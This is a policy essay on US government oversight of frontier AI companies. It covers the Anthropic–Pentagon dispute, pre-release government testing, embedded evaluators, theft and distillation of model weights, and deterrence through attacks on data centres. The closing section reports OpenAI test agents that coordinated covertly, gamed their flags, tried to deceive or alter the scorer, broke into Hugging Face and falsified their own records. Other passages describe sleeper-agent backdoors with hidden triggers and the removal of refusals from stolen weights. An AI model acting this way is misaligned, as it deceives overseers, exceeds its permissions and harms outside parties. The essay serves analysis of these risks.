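Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major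 cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies can still use Claude.

The dispute did not cripple Anthropic, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But the California court had suspended the broadest measures within a month, so the outcome is weak evidence of how they would have affected the company if they had lasted.

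### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can cut his budget, but the public has no similar power over Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product may support, it shares in military decisions without being accountable for the results. There is also a practical worry, because Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would work very badly for missile defence. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

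Michael has since described much wider limits, saying on CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, which is what many defence contractors do. This doesn't match the court record, in which Anthropic insisted on only two restrictions for the military. He may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter.

Anthropic's two limits need separate defences. On autonomous weapons, it mainly argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough. Aircraft makers similarly state the speeds and loads their planes can bear, and pilots don't see this as interference with the chain of command. Anthropic had tested Claude and knew a good deal about how it fails. But the military can run its own tests, and the objection will no longer apply if the models become reliable enough.

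The argument about surveillance is more about right and wrong, on which the company has no special expertise. It can still argue that people may refuse to sell help with something they consider wrong. It can also argue that a limit to "lawful" uses protects people less than it seems to, because government lawyers decide what the law allows, sometimes in secret. The NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years under a secret reading of the law, and an appeals court rejected that reading only in 2015, two years after a leak revealed the programme. Agencies can also buy data about people's movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine such data into profiles of almost every American.

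How much a refusal matters depends on the alternatives. If several companies have equally good models, a company that refuses only withdraws from the work, as an employee does by resigning. If just one company can do the job, its refusal is a veto. The government's complaint therefore gets stronger as the leading company pulls further ahead, but so does the worry about surveillance, because a better model makes mass surveillance easier.

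Some people would leave the decision to Congress instead of the Pentagon or the company. A statute would come from elected representatives and bind the government and all its suppliers. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The department can change it without a vote in Congress, and in June 2026 the White House ordered a revision within 90 days.

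Congress is slow, however, and it made little use of the powers it already had. The 2010 law required Hegseth to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he had considered. He sent them six identical letters that didn't mention any, and the committees didn't ask for more. A statute would also settle the surveillance question better than the weapons question, because Congress can decide which surveillance is allowed but can't make an unreliable model reliable. A maker might also still refuse to sell its model for a use Congress had permitted.

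### Google's exit from Maven and Starlink in Ukraine

In the early days of Project Maven, Google supplied software that picked out objects in drone footage. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter protesting the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Other companies took over the work, and Maven grew. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it is now one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers on classified networks.

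The military lost little when Google left, because several firms could build software to recognise objects in video and the department had months to find a replacement. A company with a long lead in a more important ability would be harder to replace. Google also wanted to leave, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military on its own terms. The Google case is a better guide to how employees can make a company refuse. In 2026, 38 people who work in AI, including employees of OpenAI and Google, backed Anthropic in court, even though both of those companies were selling to the Pentagon.

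Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the best-known example of a supplier affecting a battle. Ukraine's army came to depend on it after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked Musk to switch on coverage near Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. He declined, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered service shut down in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact with each other. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

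The Starlink comparison doesn't fit AI on a classified network, because SpaceX runs the satellites and can turn off service in an area whenever it likes, while Anthropic can't turn off an installed copy of Claude. Ukraine also had no legal power over an American company and no comparable service to switch to, whereas the United States has courts, emergency laws and other AI suppliers. The comparison fits much better for a model that runs on the company's own servers, or for an allied country that uses American AI. In June 2026 Anthropic turned off its newest models for all customers at once, although it did so because of American export controls, as Harris and Cho describe.

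### The rule against disabling a system

Three months after the break with Anthropic, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered agencies to close the capability gap. It requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blames the Biden administration for making the military dependent on single vendors.

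The memorandum enforces this by requiring agencies to end their contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a pattern of acting against the policy, including those that work only as subcontractors. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, for instance because of an urgent operation, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The exceptions are realistic, since an agency may badly need the company it is supposed to drop. But they make the threat of losing contracts weaker for the companies with the best models, because agencies are most likely to need those companies.

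The clause might not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic. It targets companies that interfere with a system already in use, whereas Anthropic wanted the department to agree to limits in advance. An agency that signs such a contract knows the limits when it signs.

### Whether a contract can secure this

A contract can take away a company's right to interfere with a system, but not its ability to do so. If an agency runs its own copy on a closed network, the lack of an internet connection already prevents most interference. If the company hosts the model itself, a contract mainly lets the agency claim damages afterward, which does little for soldiers whose system failed during an attack.

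Future versions are a harder problem. The department's lawyers told Judge Lin that the department feared Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery, "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". They also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The department said it trusted OpenAI and Google more, but if a contract cannot rule out secret changes by Anthropic, it cannot rule them out by those companies either.

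Before the department approves a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers test the model with prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people. This is a good way to find common faults, but it can miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a thousand tests have only about a 10% chance of showing a single wrongful refusal, and it takes 30,000 tests to raise the chance to 95%. If the model misbehaves only in a special situation, such as a war with a particular country, tests will reveal this only if they include that situation. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty in a model would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

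An agency could also ask to inspect the training. It would need the data, the software and people who understand both, and it still couldn't be sure of everything the model will do, because even the companies can't determine that from the model's weights.

The agency could also refuse new versions and keep one it trusts. But if the ability of the best AI doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, a year-old model is behind by a factor of eight. An agency that can't train its own frontier model therefore has to choose between falling behind and accepting new models it can't fully check.

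A contract can still make it easier for an agency to leave a supplier, and it can do this much more reliably than it can guarantee how the next model will behave. The agency can demand advance notice of changes, the right to keep running a version of the model after the contract ends, and help with switching, which Amodei offered to provide.

### Using several suppliers

NSPM-11 also orders the agencies to buy from several vendors, which the Pentagon had already started doing. Nine weeks after the break with Anthropic, it had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. For general work such as drafting and summarising, losing one supplier would now probably be only an inconvenience.

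Suppliers' decisions to refuse a request aren't independent, because the companies hire from the same small group of researchers and face the same public. If the decisions were independent and three suppliers each had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refused would be one in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance of a request that every supplier would find unacceptable, the risk that all of them refuse stays above 5% however many suppliers the agency has. Some of the eight companies also don't make frontier models, so they can't replace those that do. Several may depend on the same data centres, so one failure could affect more than one of them.

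When a supplier refuses an agency, a rival's model helps only if it is already on the network and staff know how to use it. Otherwise, the agency still faces months of switching. Keeping two or three models ready requires testing every new version of each and finding enough chips on networks that were short of them in May 2026.

Competition between suppliers also makes it harder for any of them to insist on limits. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". He was not neutral, since OpenAI is a rival, but a company does have less to gain by holding out when it knows others will accept "any lawful use". The government can see this as competition working as intended, while anyone who saw Anthropic's limits as a protection for citizens has a reason to want those limits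 in law.

Having several suppliers helps least when one of them is far ahead at a particular task. In August 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, but the NSA was still arguing that it needed Mythos.

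## What the government does not know about the companies' strongest systems

An agency can look for a substitute when a supplier refuses to sell it a model, but not when it doesn't know the model exists. The US government has several ways to learn about models before the public does, though in nearly all of them a company decides what to show and when.

### Strategic surprise

Strategic surprise occurs when a state meets a threat that it has not prepared for and that is large enough to change the course of a conflict. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine gas from thousands of cylinders. The French soldiers had no masks, and several miles of the front collapsed. A damp pad over the mouth gave some protection, and the Allies had them within weeks. A German deserter had described the cylinders days before the attack, but the officers who heard him didn't act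 on it. To avoid such a surprise, a state has to hear about a new ability in time and have people who can judge whether the report is true.

When the government learns late about a dangerous AI capability, the country can remain exposed to it for longer. Suppose a company's model finds a new way to break into power grids in January, a foreign model can do the same in July, and engineers need nine months to repair the grids. If the company tells the government at once, the engineers finish in October and the grids are exposed for three months. If the government finds out in April, they finish the following January and the grids are exposed for six months.

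Once frontier models have an ability, foreign, cheaper or open models reliably gain it soon afterwards, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The strongest models inside American companies are therefore the government's best warning of what criminals and rival states will soon have.

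Companies often use their strongest models internally for a long time before anyone outside can test them. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien write that a company might never release such a model, because outsiders could misuse it or because the company may want it mainly to speed up its own AI research.

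Companies also like to publicize their achievements, which makes the government less likely to be surprised. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 even though it wasn't selling the model to the public. But Anthropic chose when to announce it, and any company has more reason to publicize a result that impresses customers than a method that helps it stay ahead of its rivals.

### The 722 manuscripts

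On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

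Mathematicians outside the company had no access to the model, so they could not have measured this ability before the manuscripts came out. Afterwards, they could confirm many of the results quickly. About 45% came with code that lets a computer check the proof, as the Xena Project notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Few abilities that matter to a security agency are this easy to confirm from the outside. If a company announced that its model could plan a sabotage campaign, officials would have to test the model to verify the claim.

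The manuscripts show only what OpenAI chose to publish. Mathematics is closely related to the NSA's work, and by December unreleased models had also found the weaknesses in current encryption. An official who read all 722 manuscripts would still not know what the model could do with a cipher. OpenAI may have briefed the government in confidence before October, but no public federal rule required it to.

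### Testing by the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the oldest of the government's channels. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which follows Trump's order to write "super intelligence".

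CAISI tests models when companies offer them, usually before release. The James Madison Institute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered models since 2024, and AI Law Wiki (2026) lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from 5 May 2026. The tests can cover hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and government experts can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge that no company has. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 that working with CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards.

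However, CAISI can't require companies to give it access to their models, and before the May agreements companies cooperated only some of the time. Egan and colleagues note that the documents Google and xAI published with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government.

Even with access, the government needs people who understand the results. Egan and colleagues find that technical expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies", while the government is responsible for national security and holds much of the secret knowledge. CAISI received only $10 million to $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute was due to get $88 million for 2026. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. If an American tester costs $250,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's whole budget would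 pay for 40 to 80 people and leave nothing for computers.

Testers are also expensive because evaluating a frontier model takes much the same skills as training one. The best-paid job in the American budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million a year for CAISI. The total cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since that is about 0.05% of what private investors put into American AI in 2024.

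These figures leave out the NSA, which employs many more hackers and mathematicians than CAISI could and has taken over much of the testing of models' hacking ability since June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI that month to pause its public reports on models. By November, according to PBS News, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The president's staff may now hear of a dangerous model sooner, but Congress and outside researchers will hear less, and testers may find it harder to report findings the White House doesn't want to hear.

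### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In May, Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an earlier version of the order after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut this to 30 days. Sacks welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

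Under the order, the NSA and other agencies maintain a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one this way, because Congress had passed no new law authorising it and he did not invoke an existing one.

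Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, warning companies: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." This is true of a model that the NSA can buy or reach online, but the agency can't test a model that exists only inside a company unless the company lets it. Officials know least about these internal models, and a company can avoid the label for them almost as easily as it can refuse access.

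A company can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, so the order does not exclude internal models, but it gives companies no reason to submit them. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so they never start for a model that the company will not release. Even when a release is planned, the government learns about the model late. If a company uses a model for three months before sharing it with its first partners and grants the government the full 30 days, the government starts testing two months after the company started using it.

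The threshold also depends only on hacking ability. According to Egan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in 2025 on a test of laboratory problems with possible military uses. A model with this skill but only average hacking ability might never reach the NSA's threshold, though CAISI could still test it if the company offered. Theo Bearman, a commentator in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, wants the designation to consider biological, chemical and nuclear abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. He also worries that evaluators will have too little time, because outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the short periods that companies gave them.

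President Biden's 2023 executive order had a different trigger. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report regularly on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A company knows before training starts whether a model will cross such a threshold, and the threshold applies whether or not the company plans to release the model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers such a threshold useful for deciding which models to look at but a poor measure of danger, because better methods get more ability out of the same computing power and later stages of training can add abilities with little extra computing power.

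California regulates companies' internal use of AI more than the federal government does. Its SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office and protects employees who warn of dangers. As passed, it also requires large developers to send the office regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the office has few people who could check these summaries, which contain only what the companies have found.

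### How the review has worked since August

Officials controlled releases before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the resulting shutdown lasted 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

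The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials went through the finished text with companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review would apply only to the top products of American developers.

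The leading companies have taken part. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as having "critical" hacking ability, and that chief executive Sam Altman called the review productive. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google held back the model until it had finished testing with US agencies and a small group of partners. The government therefore probably gets an early look at a strong model that a company wants to sell.

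It is much less clear whether the government gets an early look at the models that come next. While discussing the Astra review, Altman said that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". Some of these may not have existed yet, and he had a product to promote. But even after spending weeks on Astra, the government could not assume that it had seen OpenAI's most capable model.

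Outsiders can't tell how good the reviews are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place. Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy, arguing that the review is really meant to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide the findings, but not the rules. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption worked for decades with published limits, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

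Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from the left that the voluntary scheme has become a licensing system in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already made the same case from the right in June. If they are correct, the pressure has mixed effects on what the government knows. A company that has watched Anthropic lose its market for 19 days will want to show officials any model it hopes to sell. But the same threat makes releasing a model riskier and keeping it for internal use more attractive, and officials have much less power over a model that never goes on sale.

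### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

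- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This includes risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

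The accord is broader than the June order. It goes beyond hacking, and its monitoring starts during training, so it should cover models that a company never releases. But the reports go no further than the company's board, so a company could comply fully without telling the government anything. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

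National Law Review compares the outside audits with those in finance and other regulated industries. Financial auditors, too, once largely policed themselves. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts, while Enron was paying it millions for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accord has no such board, although its signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

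### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had already given outsiders more access than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

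These evaluators can study unreleased models, which addresses the biggest gap in the government's own review. Such access has already let METR discover that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration.

However, METR published that finding, so officials could read it like everyone else. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners are government employees whose agency can order a bank to change what it does. METR and the other evaluators have private agreements with the companies. Unless those agreements or a new law require it, the evaluators do not have to tell the government anything beyond what they publish. The redacted parts of their publications may be the ones an intelligence service would most like to read.

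Evaluators without security clearance also can't recognise every danger. A model might work out a method that the NSA has used in secret for years, and an outsider would see it as just one clever idea among many. CAISI and the NSA know the secrets but see only the models that companies bring them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough and wants mandatory incident reports and greater visibility into how companies use models internally.

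### Why companies hold information back

Companies have legitimate reasons for not telling the government everything, the most familiar being trade secrets. Anthropic explained that its public report was thin because details could show others how to make faster progress. A rival can also learn where to look just from hearing that something is possible. But these are much stronger reasons not to publish information than not to share it with officials in confidence. Drug companies give regulators their manufacturing methods, and a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime. Officials also mostly need to know what a model can do, which a company can show them without revealing how it trained the model.

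The fear of leaks is better founded, since the NSA itself lost control of the Windows hacking tool later used in the WannaCry attack. A company can reduce the risk by letting officials test the model on the company's own servers, so that the weights stay there. The test results would still end up in government files, and a list of new ways to attack a power grid is worth stealing. But the company has the same list in its own files, so withholding it from the government doesn't remove the risk of theft.

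The risk of government misuse is harder to address. The NSA tests models for hacking ability and also wants to use them to hack foreign networks, so a company that reports a dangerous skill may be helping the agency attack those networks. The order provides for limits on how agencies use the models they receive, but those limits are in the secret framework. Officials could also use the process to play favourites. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that they could turn it against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other side. It accepts that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate,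 and no public evidence shows that the review has favoured a party. Companies still have to plan for favouritism, because they would have little chance of detecting it.

De Mooy proposes rules that would make this less likely. Officials would have to give written reasons for restricting a model, and companies could appeal the decision and could release a model once the time for review ran out. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. These rules would protect companies that share information, and they are a better answer to the fear of misuse than leaving officials uninformed.

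Disclosing test results can also hurt a company's business. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the police or the press in tests, it drew criticism, although later tests found similar behaviour in several rival models. Egan and colleagues also mention a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, since the results might expose it to lawsuits or new rules. Requiring every company to report the same tests would remove much of the disadvantage of disclosing first. It would not resolve the concern about lawsuits. Egan and colleagues suggest that the government consider protecting companies from liability in return for information.

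## Theft of the models and loss of control over them

A government keeps its warhead designs and nerve agents in its own guarded buildings, but the weights of the strongest AI models are stored in data centres that private companies own or rent. Those companies could fail to stop someone from copying the weights, or could lose control of what their own models do.

### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the result of everything the company spent on chips, data and researchers. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because a thief who copies them can use the model directly.

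An AI model that is expensive to build can still fit on a portable disk. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the company lets only one megabit per second leave the server that holds the weights, copying takes about six months. This gives security staff far longer to notice the theft, but it does not stop an employee who can carry the weights out on a disk.

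The thief also escapes much of the model's protection. Filters that detect misuse run on the company's servers, so they don't cover the stolen copy, and with some further training he can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. He still needs chips to run the model, and his copy becomes outdated as the company develops newer ones.

Internal models are the most valuable target. In the earlier example, an agency gets a model nine months after the company finishes it. A foreign intelligence service that copied the model after one month would have it eight months before the agency. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about the strongest American models than American security officials do.

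An intruder might alter a model instead of copying it. In experiments, researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests and misbehave later. An agency could install such a model without knowing, since ordinary testing would probably miss a rare trigger for the misbehavior.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation lets someone copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the company that owns it. They open accounts with the company, send its model a great many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. Their model improves at the kinds of task they asked about but much less at everything else, and they need a decent model and plenty of chips to begin with. They also can't distill a model until the company sells access to it.

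The method works well within those limits. The Cipher Brief describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to pass the reasoning ability of its own large R1 model to smaller ones. The article also mentions claims that DeepSeek had trained an earlier model, V3, partly on ChatGPT's answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange ran to a thousand words, the total would be about 16 billion words, roughly a thousandth of what it takes to train a large model from scratch. But the companies could choose exchanges that taught the skills their models lacked. In April the White House took up the complaint and accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China rejected the accusation.

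The models Anthropic released in September have "anti-distillation mechanisms", according to *What’s inside Anthropic Claude Fable, Mythos 5.1* (Nusca, 2026). A company can also block suspicious accounts or hide a model's step-by-step reasoning. But its business is selling the model's answers, so some distillation will probably continue. Distillation can shorten a rival's lag, but theft of an internal model could eliminate it immediately.

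### The five security levels and where the companies stand

RAND's report grades security by the attackers a company should be able to stop. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways to gain access to the weights. Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The table shows RAND's rough upper limits on the resources for a single operation.

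| Level | Attackers the company should stop | Resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

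In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the frontier companies at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates, because companies don't publish such ratings. If they are right, a frontier company could probably stop a criminal gang from stealing its models, but not a foreign intelligence service that made the theft a priority.

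A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, so companies at least have a description of what the top security level would require. Reaching that level is slow and expensive. Researchers use the weights every day, and each added safeguard slows their experiments. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams that want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. A company that isolates its models before its rivals do may fall behind them, even though the country would benefit if every company did so.

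The same article notes that anyone can download the weights of most known Chinese frontier models. That leaves little for the United States to steal, so it can't discourage theft by threatening to do the same.

### Known break-ins

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA on a public forum within about a week of Meta sending it to approved researchers. LLaMA was well behind the frontier. The same year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read details of how its AI worked. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of doing so to benefit China.

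The case involving the most advanced model happened in April 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced the model's limited release. The intruders could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. But the model's main safeguard, the list of approved users, failed within a day.

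No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, but this is weak evidence that none has, since a competent intelligence service would conceal the theft.

The Cipher Brief article argues that companies can't handle this threat alone. Only the government can spy on the hackers, and it can warn companies when they become targets. It might also set security guidelines and name one agency to help. (NSPM-11 has since provided for security partnerships of this kind.) Such help would cost little compared with what it protects, and the government wouldn't need to hold the models.

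### Why a rival state might attack the data centres

A rival that can't steal a lead in AI might try to destroy it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state watching a rival come close to building AI that far exceeds human ability. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Both outcomes threaten the watching state's survival, so it has a reason to act before the project succeeds. It could start with covert hacking to degrade a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. If every power expects this response, none should dare to seek dominance. They call this Mutual Assured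 AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The theory of Hendrycks and colleagues is about states, but in the United States the projects belong to companies. A company that came close to dominance would turn its data centres into military targets, perhaps before its own government knew how close the company was. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI facilities far from cities. They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Data centres have already been attacked in an ordinary war, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026.

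Deterrence of this kind depends on knowing when a rival is about to achieve dominance, which is very hard to see from outside. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a project is close to dominance, and that spies raise an alarm in 90% of those years and 10% of the others. Only about 16% of alarms would then be correct, and a state that attacked on every alarm would start roughly five needless conflicts for each justified one. A state that waited for better evidence might act too late. The problem is smaller with nuclear weapons, because a missile launch is visible and retaliation can follow it.

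Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency into data centres, which would reduce false alarms. But inspectors who learn enough to judge how far along a project is will also learn a good deal that would be useful to a thief. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat than bombing because it is less dangerous if the alarm is false. But the victim would probably blame a spoiled training run on an ordinary fault and start again, so the sabotage would delay the project without deterring anyone. The theory is more convincing about why a frightened government might attack than about why no government would need to.

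### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

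OpenAI was testing several models, including one it had not released, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Faults in the test made some exercises impossible, and agents given those exercises began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents could install software from the same internal store, and on 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages there for others.

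Within hours, more than 50 agents were using this makeshift message board. About 1,200 eventually joined and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had worked on tasks that came from it, directly or through others.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. In their written reasoning, they assumed that OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they got the flags, so they set out to deceive or alter it. As part of this effort, they began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around.

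The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't establish why so many ended at once.

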